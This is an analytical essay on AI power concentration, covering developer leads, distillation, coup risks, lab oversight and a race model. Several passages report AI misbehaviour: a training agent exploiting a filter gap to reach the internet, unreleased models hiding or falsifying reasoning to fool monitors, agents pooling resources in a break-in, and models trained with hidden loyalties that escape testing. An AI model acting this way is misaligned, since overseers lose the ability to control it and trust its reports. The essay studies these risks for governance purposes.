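Liability law can give companies a reason to pay for checks on their AI agents. A business that must pay for the damage its agents do will want to catch their mistakes first, and its insurer may insist that a second model from another developer check their work. This works best when a court can trace the harm to one company that can afford to pay, and poorly for Critch's disaster, in which thousands of firms would each have contributed a little.

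Tracing harm would be easier if every agent carried an identity that linked it to a responsible person or company. A bank could then refuse to deal with anonymous agents, and a victim would know whom to sue. Someone with an open-weight model could still run an agent without an identity, but many services would refuse to deal with it. Criminals would try to steal identities, as they already steal accounts.

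Market rules can limit interactions that no single company controls. Stock exchanges stop trading when prices fall too fast, which gives people time to see what is happening. Regulators could set similar limits on the speed and size of deals between agents. They could also require essential services to keep a backup that does not depend on the same underlying model, so one bad update could not disable every hospital in a region.

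Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, extend this idea to general AI itself. They argue that AGI might first appear as a group of agents with complementary skills, none of which is an AGI on its own, so developers who test each agent separately could miss it. They propose that agents trade in markets partly isolated from the wider economy, with records that auditors can inspect, reputations that agents can lose, and human oversight. The Hugging Face break-in illustrates the concern, because the agents pooled their discoveries and computing power, which made the group more capable than its members. The markets would need strong isolation, however, since OpenAI had tried to isolate those agents too.

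### When another system adds safety

Engineers distinguish between parts that back each other up and parts that all have to work. In the argument from numbers, the holders of a dangerous AI are like parts that all have to work, because one failure is enough for a catastrophe. People who hope that AI systems will check one another see them as parts that back each other up. If ten systems each fail 1% of the time, independently, and harm occurs only when all ten fail, harm will practically never occur.

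Whether an additional AI system serves as a check or becomes another part that can fail depends on what it is allowed to do. A bank adds a check when it has a second model review payments before the money leaves, but letting that model make payments as well adds another way for the system to fail. The reviewer also needs to make different mistakes from the first model, see the same evidence, and be able to stop the payment in time. Such checks suit invoices and software updates, which people can hold back for an hour. They are of little use against an act that one holder of an AI system can complete alone and nobody can undo, such as releasing a pathogen.

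Broad access does not guarantee that AI systems will check one another well. A billion users relying on three very similar frontier models might get only one or two independent answers to a hard question. A sole developer could still create good checks by training its monitors on different data, using older models and people alongside them, and giving outside inspectors the power to halt its work. But it would have to choose to do so, whereas a competitor has its own reasons to look for faults and publish them.

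Shared errors would be particularly dangerous in military warning systems. If two rival powers used similar models to interpret radar and satellite data, both models might mistake the same harmless event for an attack. Each side would then see the other raise its alert level and could take that as independent confirmation, even though the same flaw had caused both alarms.

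## Whether a lead can be kept and turned into dominance

How long a leading developer can stay ahead matters to supporters of both concentrated development and broad access. Nobody can limit the most capable AI to one or a few trustworthy holders if rivals match every new model within months. Supporters of commercial services expect similar AI to be on sale to everyone, so that nobody gains what Drexler calls a superpower. But if a lead grows by itself, customers fall further behind the leader, and buying access does not give them a share of the leader's power.

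Even a long lead is not the same as dominance. A company could stay a year ahead of its competitors for a decade and become very rich without being able to impose its will on anyone.

### How AI research could widen the gap

A lead could grow if AI does AI research. The leading developer would have its best model suggest experiments, write the code for them and interpret the results. This would speed up research, so the next model would arrive sooner and be better at research than the last. A rival with a weaker model would get less help each time and fall further behind.

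Diminishing returns work against this, because researchers usually make the easiest discoveries first. Suppose that each new model makes research 30% faster. If each improvement takes 20% more work than the one before, it takes about 8% less time, and the eleventh improvement takes less than half as long as the first. If each takes 50% more work, it takes about 15% longer, and the eleventh takes more than four times as long as the first.

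Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. If a project spends half its time writing code and half waiting for experiments to finish, an AI that writes code ten times as fast makes the whole project only 1.8 times as fast. Experiments account for most of AI companies' spending on computing power, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. Limited computing power slows every developer, but it has the least effect on the one with the most chips.

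Leaks can narrow the gap again. Rivals read the leader's papers, hire its staff, train on its models' answers or steal its secrets. If a follower gets each discovery a few months later and at a fraction of the cost, it also benefits from the leader's faster research.

The table below shows how much the lead depends on whether the follower speeds up too. It measures progress in months at the present speed, and the leader always starts six months ahead.

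| Leader's speed | Follower's speed | Leader's advantage after six months | Time the follower then needs to reach the leader's current level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present speed | Present speed | 6 months of progress | 6 months |
| 5 times | 5 times | 6 months of progress | About 5 weeks |
| 5 times | 4 times | 12 months of progress | 3 months |
| 5 times | Present speed | 30 months of progress | 30 months |

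Suppose that the follower also reaches five times the present speed, but six months after the leader. It will still be six months behind, but the gap between their models will equal 30 months of progress at today's speed. The leader's advantage can therefore grow even if its lead in months stays the same. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi estimated in July that the best Chinese model was about six months behind. He thought this was fewer months than before but added that "the months are denser now".

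### Evidence that the leaders are pulling away

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Claude "leads" when it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. AI at least collaborated with people in more than 90% of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. About 30,000 AI agents were working on research and engineering at any time.

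Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for estimating how much AI research is led by AI, and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky (Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*). The share of work that AI leads also doesn't measure how much faster research is going. In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast (Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026)). Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates, with low confidence, that an earlier model sped up staff's work by about 1.55 times.

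Even a modest speed-up matters if only the leader has it. A leader that progressed 1.5 times as fast as its follower would turn a six-month lead into a twelve-month lead within a year. The actual difference in speed is probably smaller, because followers have AI assistants too.

Computing power is much more unequal. Epoch AI calculates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and that OpenAI spent even more. The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. In the most extreme scenario Anthropic describes, AI improves itself without human help and only computing power limits its pace (The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*). Whoever owned the most chips would then also have the fastest research.

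CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that experts at a workshop disagreed about how likely AI research is to speed up that much, but warns that such a speedup could come as a major strategic surprise.

So far, a small group of American companies shares the lead. In March 2026, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI within 25 points of each other in a rating based on people's votes. A 25-point difference means voters would prefer the higher-rated model about 54% of the time. These votes may miss differences on very hard tasks, but they don't show any developer far ahead of its closest competitors.

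### Kimi K3 and the measured lag

On 16 July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and published the weights later that month. American officials and AI executives had taken comfort in estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). K3 also came third in a general ranking of model intelligence.

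By mid-September, K3 had fallen to ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). K3 was also never equally close to the leading models in every field. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American governments' AI evaluators, found its hacking ability well below that of the newest frontier models.

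Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones range from about four to ten months. The most recent estimate is in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which lists the group's findings by date. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives figures from AISI, the British evaluator. *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, from Digital Watch, reports an American government test, and *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, from Tom's Hardware, covers an estimate by Mozilla.

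| Evaluator and date | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4's general ability | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks that models can complete | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The choice of test explains part of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 tests and finds that open models lag by 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and by 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how models handle unfamiliar work. All these estimates leave out the stronger models that developers keep in-house.

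The gap narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI had measured in hacking through most of 2025. AISI warned, however, that open models might not repeat the sudden jump that Anthropic's Mythos Preview made in April 2026. Five months after that jump, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete attack programs about as well as Mythos Preview, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). In this field, then, an exceptional advance gave only months of safety.

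The gap may grow again. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind as export controls and a crackdown on distillation put pressure on their developers.

Weights are also of limited use without chips. K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup needs at least 64 AI chips. A follower with an equally good model but a tenth of the computing power could run only about a tenth as many copies, which matters a great deal if the copies are doing research.

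### Copying and theft

Chinese models are better than the country's computing power would suggest. Researchers cited by 80,000 Hours estimate that, on computing power alone, they should be about 13 months behind American models, but they are only about six and a half months behind. Distillation explains part of the difference. An American developer may spend heavily on teaching a model by trial and error to solve hard problems. A rival can then ask that model millions of questions, record how it solves them and train its own model to do the same.

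In September 2026, Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Researchers disagree about how much this helped:

- The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, call distillation the core of the companies' strategy.
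- The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that it closes about half the gap, as much as having four times as many chips would.
- Epoch AI tentatively thinks that it can save several-fold in computing power, but probably not enough to make up for having ten times less.
- Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, accepts that it is useful but denies that it is the main cause of Chinese progress.

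These views are not fully opposed, because Chinese researchers could have made most of their progress themselves and still have gained six months of it by copying.

Distillation complicates the case for commercial services. When a company sells public access to its best model, rival developers can train their own models on its outputs, even if its terms forbid this. The copied skills often end up in open-weight models, so capability spreads more widely than the company intends, and the company cannot withdraw it. Keeping the best model in-house prevents this, so the arrangement with the least public access is also the one that best protects a lead.

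Providers can make copying harder without withdrawing from the market. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that copiers collect by 90–99%, though the defences might cost it 5–7% of its revenue and their effect may not last.

A leader that slows down may therefore lose less of its lead than people often assume. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind American ones if they had no way to follow them. If American companies held each new model back for six more months, their rivals would also get new material to learn from six months later. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) also distinguishes what Chinese developers can do alone from what they get from the United States. This supports one argument for concentration, that a leader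 can use its lead to pause for safety, but only while rivals keep up largely by copying.

Theft of a model's weights could end a lead immediately because the thief would have the leader's actual model, whereas distillation produces an imperfect imitation after months of work. Outsiders know much less about theft than about distillation, because a provider can count suspicious messages that suggest distillation but may never notice a successful theft. In testimony to the US Senate in April 2026, Toner (2026) found strong evidence of distillation by Chinese companies.

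But whoever steals a model does not get the leader's chips, so the thief would match the leader at first and then fall behind again if it had less computing power for the next round of research. China's supply of computing power depends partly on American policy. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027, much of it rented in other countries. Stricter rules could lengthen the American lead, at least until China makes enough good chips of its own.

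### From better AI to power over others

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note that its publisher describes as work in progress, sets out how a lead might become dominance. The argument has four steps:

1. The first project to build AGI learns to align it, so the project's leaders decide whom the AI obeys.
2. The AGI speeds up AI research so much that superintelligence soon follows.
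3. The project uses superintelligence to automate almost the whole economy and quickly build an army.
4. Unless others stop it in time, it disarms every other military power and prevents anyone else from building superintelligence.

Forethought calls the details speculative. The outcome depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts and whether the project can manage without outside suppliers. Forethought also sees a serious possibility that little happens because progress meets bottlenecks and competitors soon catch up. A private company is less likely than a government to complete the last step, since its own government starts with far more force and can take over the company.

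Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the argument more confidently in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected automated researchers to make a decade of progress in AI methods in a year or less. He argued that superintelligence would then speed up weapons research, and that a lead of a year or two could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. He estimated that the coalition's technology was perhaps 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's.

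His comparison shows how much faster research might have to become for a lead to produce dominance. For a six-month lead to equal 20 to 30 years of progress at today's pace, research would have to run 40 to 60 times as fast as it does now. At five times the present speed, the same lead would equal two and a half years. Anthropic's research has not yet doubled in speed. A year of AI progress is not equivalent to a year of weapons progress, and a smaller lead might be enough in a field such as hacking, where a new ability can be used at once.

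In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that better AI changes the world slowly. They distinguish three stages: inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people to change how they work. They expect the last stage to take decades. Factories that replaced steam engines with electric motors, for example, gained little until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, because even a very intelligent system needs money, equipment and permission to act.

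Physical work also limits how fast weapons programmes can move. Suppose a new missile interceptor takes two years to design and four to build and deploy. AI that makes design 100 times as fast cuts the total from six years to just over four. A rival six months behind would have a similar design long before the first system was ready. A leader would have to speed up construction as well, which is why Forethought's scenario depends on an automated economy.

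The sceptics' examples mostly concern organisations constrained by customers, regulators and staff. A government preparing for war can ignore some of those constraints, and an attack on a rival's computer networks needs no new factories. But nuclear retaliation is difficult to prevent with software alone. Submarines at sea are hard to find and to reach through a network, and if the leading country missed only a few, it could still lose several cities.

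Current evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor more than Aschenbrenner. Followers are months behind, research has sped up less than twofold, and even the organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found flaws much faster than anyone could repair them. A sudden change is still possible, since Claude's share of leading research work rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months.

### Observations that would decide the dispute

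The best sign of self-sustaining research would be a developer whose progress kept accelerating while its supply of chips stayed about the same. If progress sped up only when the developer bought more chips, its pace would still depend on money and electricity. Anthropic's estimates of who leads the work cannot show which is happening without a measure of how fast results arrive.

Researchers should track the gap in ability as well as in months. In May, Epoch AI found that a four-month lag amounted to 8 points on its general index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If the gap grew to 16 points while the lag stayed at four months, the leaders would be pulling away.

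The defences against distillation provide a natural experiment on how much Chinese developers depend on copying. If the defences hold and Chinese models slip towards 13 months behind during 2027, copying was a large part of their success. If the defences hold but the lag stays near six months, Chinese developers can keep up without copying, and no American company can count on a long lead. The comparison is fair only if the supply of chips changes little.

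The time it takes to get from an AI-made design to equipment in use would be a better indicator of whether a lead can become dominance than another test score. Forethought's scenario would become much more plausible if a leader used AI to build chip factories, robots or weapons in months instead of years. A reliable way to find submarines would also make it much more plausible, even if the leader's AI were only slightly better than everyone else's.

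## What a single developer could do with its position

Supporters of concentrated development hope that a developer with a long lead would use it to pause for safety and then share the benefits. Its leaders might instead keep the best AI for themselves, or help a small group take over the government. Even with good intentions, they might lose control of a model that nobody outside the company has tested. Rival states would have to judge these possibilities from the outside, and would worry about the leaders' successors too.

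### One Western project or several

In their essay for Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson ask what would change if Western countries merged their AGI work into a single project. They expect a merger to reduce racing between Western companies and to concentrate power. They cannot tell whether it would ease or intensify the race with China, or whether it would make theft of the model and the research more or less likely.

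A merged project would have no Western competitor, so it could spend more time on safety. The gain might be small, since governments could regulate several companies instead, and teams inside one project can also compete. Competition can also make AI safer. Companies look for faults in each other's models, publish safety research to seem responsible, and sell safer products if customers can tell the difference.

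The effect on China is harder to predict. By pooling its chips, the United States might lengthen its lead and so be able to pause later. Suppose it is six months ahead and a merger makes its research 25% faster. After two years, it would be a year ahead if China's pace stayed the same. But if China responded by merging its own projects and became 50% faster, the American lead would be gone by then.

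Hadshar and Davidson add that a single project might be bureaucratic and less inventive. China might also try to slow it down, for instance by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Stopping at the critical moment would be politically difficult for a project founded to beat China, however far ahead it was.

Merging AI projects would leave only one model to guard, but it would also create a more tempting target. Some weaknesses grow with the number of staff and buildings, so one enormous project could have more of them than several smaller ones. Spies might also start targeting it earlier, before its defences were ready. Without a merger, the government could still give several companies the protection it would give to one.

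The paper tentatively concludes that a merger would do more harm than good. It argues that regulation can restrain Western companies and that several companies can protect their models well enough, so a merger would add little safety while concentrating power to an extreme degree. This conclusion would need to be reconsidered if several companies could not keep their weights secure, if regulation failed, or if China did not speed up.

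Their conclusion also depends on how likely they think AI is to escape human control. They put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. If a merger cut that risk by a tenth, the reduction would be less than one percentage point by their estimate, but five points for someone who starts at 50%. A pessimist about alignment could accept everything else in the essay and still reasonably prefer a single project. The commenter who replied with Bostrom's urn made a similar argument.

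Hadshar and Davidson argue that rising costs reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. If a training run costs $100 billion and AGI earns $250 billion, two developers can each pay for a run, split the revenue and make a profit. They are answering people who think the question is pointless because rising costs will leave only one developer anyway.

### Why competitors sell access

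Competition also affects how much of its AI a developer sells. Barak expects it to push companies with similar models to release them, but a sole developer would not face that pressure. It might still sell access for the money or because its charter requires it, but its leaders could raise the price, sell only older models or rewrite the charter. Hadshar and Davidson write that a single project's openness would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". They have seen no plan that would reliably stop such a project from ignoring its own rules once it was powerful.

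Anthropic and OpenAI have held back their strongest models despite competition, but competition limits how long they can do so. If a company waited a year, a rival would probably offer an equally good model by then, perhaps with open weights. A single Western project would still face some of this pressure from Chinese developers, unless the project's government banned their models.

Hadshar and Davidson suggest two rules to stop any leader from pulling too far ahead. The leader would have to sell cheap access to a model almost as good as its best. It would also have to sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best one. Effective computing power counts better methods as well as more chips. Buyers would be about a year behind if it grew tenfold in a year, but only two months behind if faster AI research produced the same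 growth in two months. However, every sale would create another set of weights to protect from theft.

### Three routes to a coup

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how a few people, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power in a country, including an established democracy. The plotters might be company executives, military officers or a head of government.

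The first route is to replace the people a coup depends on with AI. The people who drive the tanks, run the ministries and keep the electricity on can refuse to help. In August 1991, a coup in Moscow failed after elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. Plotters with obedient military robots and AI officials would not have to persuade soldiers or civil servants to cooperate.

Wide access would do little to stop armed robots. It could help journalists, judges and opposition parties notice the preparations and organise against them, but a general strike would not achieve much if AI could do the strikers' work. The armed forces would need better protections of their own, such as AI that refuses illegal orders or that acts only when several independent officials agree. Barak doubts that governments would deploy AI able to disobey in a nuclear crisis. They might more readily accept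 AI that would refuse to attack their own parliament.

A hidden loyalty is harder to detect. Someone trains a model to secretly serve one person's interests while appearing to serve the user. A few engineers could do this on an executive's orders, and a disloyal model that helped train its successors could pass the loyalty on. If an army then bought the model to run its drones, the plotters would control them without needing access to the drones themselves.

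Ordinary testing could easily miss a model's hidden loyalty. If the model reveals it in one conversation in a million, a random sample of 10,000 test conversations would have only a 1% chance of including such a conversation. A billion customers would have many more chances to notice something odd, and open weights would let outside researchers examine the model directly. But if the model were disloyal, such wide use would also give the plotters enormous influence. Having several developers helps more reliably, because an army can ask one company to inspect another's model.

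The third route is exclusive access. A small group could use the best AI to plan its moves, break into its opponents' networks and design new weapons, while everyone else had something much weaker. Wide access helps most against this route, provided that people can use models close to the strongest and can keep using them during the crisis. A company that hosts its model could cut off a parliament's account during a coup. It could not do so if the weights were open, though an executive running a million copies of a model would still have a large advantage over a newspaper running ten.

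For this reason, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to share their most powerful capabilities with several independent institutions. A legislature, a court and an auditor could then use them without public access. This is a form of vetted access in which users are chosen because they can restrain the developer and the government, rather than because they need to repair software.

A single project would make all three routes easier. It would employ most of the experts who could recognise a hidden loyalty, and no competitor would have a reason to expose one. Hadshar and Davidson point out that a single project would also work more closely with the government. A president has limited time and could direct one project far more closely than five.

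### Rulers who no longer need their citizens

Governments might also neglect or mistreat their citizens without a coup. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago compares AI with oil. Where a government gets most of its money from a natural resource instead of taxes, ordinary citizens often do worse than in countries with more varied economies. Rulers there gain little from paying for schools or hospitals, because their income doesn't depend on citizens being educated or healthy. Drago expects governments and companies that replace workers with AI to have the same incentives, with much more at stake.

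Drago and Rudolf Laine developed the idea in a series of essays with the same title. They argue that citizens now have bargaining power because leaders cannot have an economy or an army without them. Companies likewise offer high salaries because they need talented staff. If AI can do the work and the fighting, people lose this power even if every law stays the same.

*When capital buys intelligence*, a reply on LessWrong, contrasts Norway, which spends its oil money on generous public services, with Equatorial Guinea, where little of the oil money reaches the population. The comparison shows that countries can avoid the resource curse. It also suggests that timing matters, because Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil. Citizens will find it easier to win a legal share of AI income while employers and armies still need them.

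Wide access would not remove the problem. Even people with excellent AI subscriptions would be unable to sell their labor if AI did all the work more cheaply, and five competing companies could replace as many workers as one. Competition would at least lower prices, so that customers received more of the gains, and no single company would supply most of the government's income. The problem could also affect strategic stability, because rulers who need neither soldiers nor taxpayers risk less at home when they start a war.

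### Losing control inside the developer

All these dangers assume that the AI obeys somebody. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), a November report for Axios, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that unreleased models had become difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the companies could solve these problems, while others wanted them to stop training new models.

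Worried employees are probably more willing to talk to a reporter than contented ones, so the report cannot show how common these views are. But Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed part of the report in August when he said that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have discussed reserving future frontier models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility begins in training. OpenAI's experience supports this. Once its employees start to use a model, they can give it access to the wider internet and to the company's messages, code and computer systems, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon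 models* (2026) describes how limited use by staff revealed failures that earlier tests had missed in a model built for long tasks. The company suspended access to the model.

#### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced work twice in about three months. The first pause, announced in August, followed the break-in at Hugging Face and stopped some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI also cited early evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might reach the highest level of hacking ability defined in its safety rules.

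The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. An agent in training had to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using a stored copy of the web. When its search tool returned irrelevant results, it tried and failed to query other search engines with code. It later found a gap in the filter that handles internet addresses and used it to reach a public chatbot, although the training already penalised such behaviour. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* quotes the company admitting that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet.

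OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models, and resumed on 1 October with those models cut off from the internet. It also abandoned training the model involved in the incident. Another safeguard had failed, but a second AI that watches the training had detected the incident, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*.

The company has since built a central system, Control Room, that must approve each research job before the model produces an answer. If staff or the monitoring AI orders a stop, the answers end within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, frontier research stops until the system is working again.

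Deciding to pause AI work can take much longer than pausing it. Under rules described in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the work. An agent could do a lot in that hour if it works much faster than people.

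These safeguards protect against an AI that disobeys the company, but not against executives who misuse an obedient one, because the executives control the switch.

### What it costs to withhold a model

Withholding a dangerous model keeps criminals from using it and competitors from copying its answers. But the developer's staff can still use it to build the next model, so the gap between the developer and everyone else grows. Withholding the model also means that fewer people look for its faults.

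Suppose a model does something dangerous once in ten million uses. If 5,000 employees each use it 100 times a day, this will happen about once every 20 days, and they may not notice. If a billion customers each use it ten times a week, it will happen about 1,000 times a week. Somebody would soon report the fault, but it could already have done great harm. Wide release is therefore a good way to discover faults only when each occurrence does little damage, because a single occurrence of a worse fault could kill thousands of people.

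The US government's review of new models does not fill this gap well. In June, President Trump ordered a voluntary review of frontier models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). A developer that never releases a model might never have to decide whether to submit it. Models that companies consider too dangerous to sell could then receive less government scrutiny than the ones they sell.

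Outsiders can test a model before its public release. Kokotajlo proposes letting thousands of researchers test internal models under close monitoring, which would reveal many more faults without giving criminals access. But the developer could still pull ahead unless it also limited its own use of the model, for example by keeping it out of AI research until it had passed the outside tests.

### The defence of a sole developer

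Someone who favours a single developer can agree that all these dangers exist but argue that institutions can control them. Countries already trust central banks and armies with powers that nobody else has, and restrain them with laws, inspections and rules about who may decide what.

Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. At the highest level of danger, the framework requires safeguards during development even if the company does not plan to release the model. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework.

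This arrangement is weak because the leaders can overrule the advisers and all three groups belong to the same company. Dividing authority works better when the parties are independent and each has a veto. If the members of all three groups owe their jobs to one person, winning over all three may be little harder than winning over one. Similarly, AI checkers add little to each other when they share a blind spot.

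Law can provide some of that independence. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general AI models already shape how companies manage serious risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company's practices fit both, including for cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Courts could apply similar rules to a sole developer. But a government might hesitate to punish the only company that could supply its army, whereas it could replace one of several suppliers.

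#### The auditors due by the end of 2026

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI). They agreed to monitor their models during training as well as after release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The accord could therefore cover models that the June review misses. The companies accepted dates on 3 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

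| Commitment | Date | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | The team works for the company it monitors |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | No date for finishing the audit |
| Announce a timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 | When the controls will be working |
| Have minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 | How strict the standards will be |
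| Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | The companies only "aim" to do this |

The commitments are voluntary. Trump called them "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Democrats in Congress objected that a task force cannot replace legally enforceable safeguards. The government may go further, since its task force is expected to examine whether AI companies should be legally required to report security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*).

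Investors rely on financial audits, but the accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved Enron's misleading accounts while earning large fees from the company. An auditor of an AI developer will be more credible if the developer cannot dismiss it for reporting bad news and if it can publish its findings.

The scope of the audit matters just as much. The companies promised controls to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor who checked only for this could miss a hidden loyalty that an executive had given a model. To find that loyalty, the auditor would need the training data, a record of who changed it, and enough access to test the model for weeks.

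#### Several companies could be captured too

A defender of concentration can also point out that plotters might capture several companies as well as one. If they have a 20% chance of gaining control of any given developer, then with five independent developers they have only a 0.03% chance of capturing all five, but a 67% chance of capturing at least one.

Whether having several developers is safer therefore depends on how many of them the plotters need. Exclusive access to one company's models gives plotters little advantage if four other companies sell models just as good. But plotters who rely on hidden loyalties may need only the company that supplies the army. In that case, having five developers gives them more targets and adds no protection unless the army buys from several developers and has each check the others' work.

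The five companies may not be independent. A government can put pressure on all of them at once, and in June a single government order made Anthropic withdraw its best models worldwide. If the head of government is the plotter, the number of companies matters less than whether courts, legislators and employees can refuse to cooperate. Having several companies still helps those people, because an engineer who resigns in protest can find another job and take the evidence to experts who work elsewhere.

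## How companies and rival states react to a leader and to shared access

Developers and governments watch one another, so sharing AI or withholding it also changes what rivals do. A company that is behind may skip safety tests to catch up, while a state may spy, bargain for access or attack. Companies are the simpler case because a company that loses a race loses money and influence but does not become vulnerable to a foreign army.

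### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and only the first one affects the outcome. Each team has a skill level, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of c − s wins. Its AI then works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, however careful the other teams were.

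Two other numbers describe the race:

- **Skill range (µ).** Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is large, skill decides the race and a team gains little by skipping precautions.
- **Hostility (e).** A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a competitor's success at 1 − e. If e is 0, it does not mind who wins. If e is 1, a competitor's success is as bad as a disaster.

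A team that lowers its safety a little is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If n teams know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, each chooses:

s = µ / (en)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With µ = 2 and e = 1, they would do so if there were two teams, but if there were five, they would choose a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60% risk of disaster.

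If each team knows only its own skill, x, it chooses:

s = x / (en − e + 1)

Weak teams therefore take the biggest risks.

If everyone's skill is public, the outcome depends on the gap, Δ, between the best team and the second-best. To overtake, the second team would have to be less safe than the leader by Δ. Winning would then be worth s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win would be worth s(1 − e). The second team stays back as long as the leader's safety is no higher than:

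s = Δ / e

The formulas give these chances of disaster when µ = 2:

| Teams | Hostility | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own skill | Everyone's skill is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

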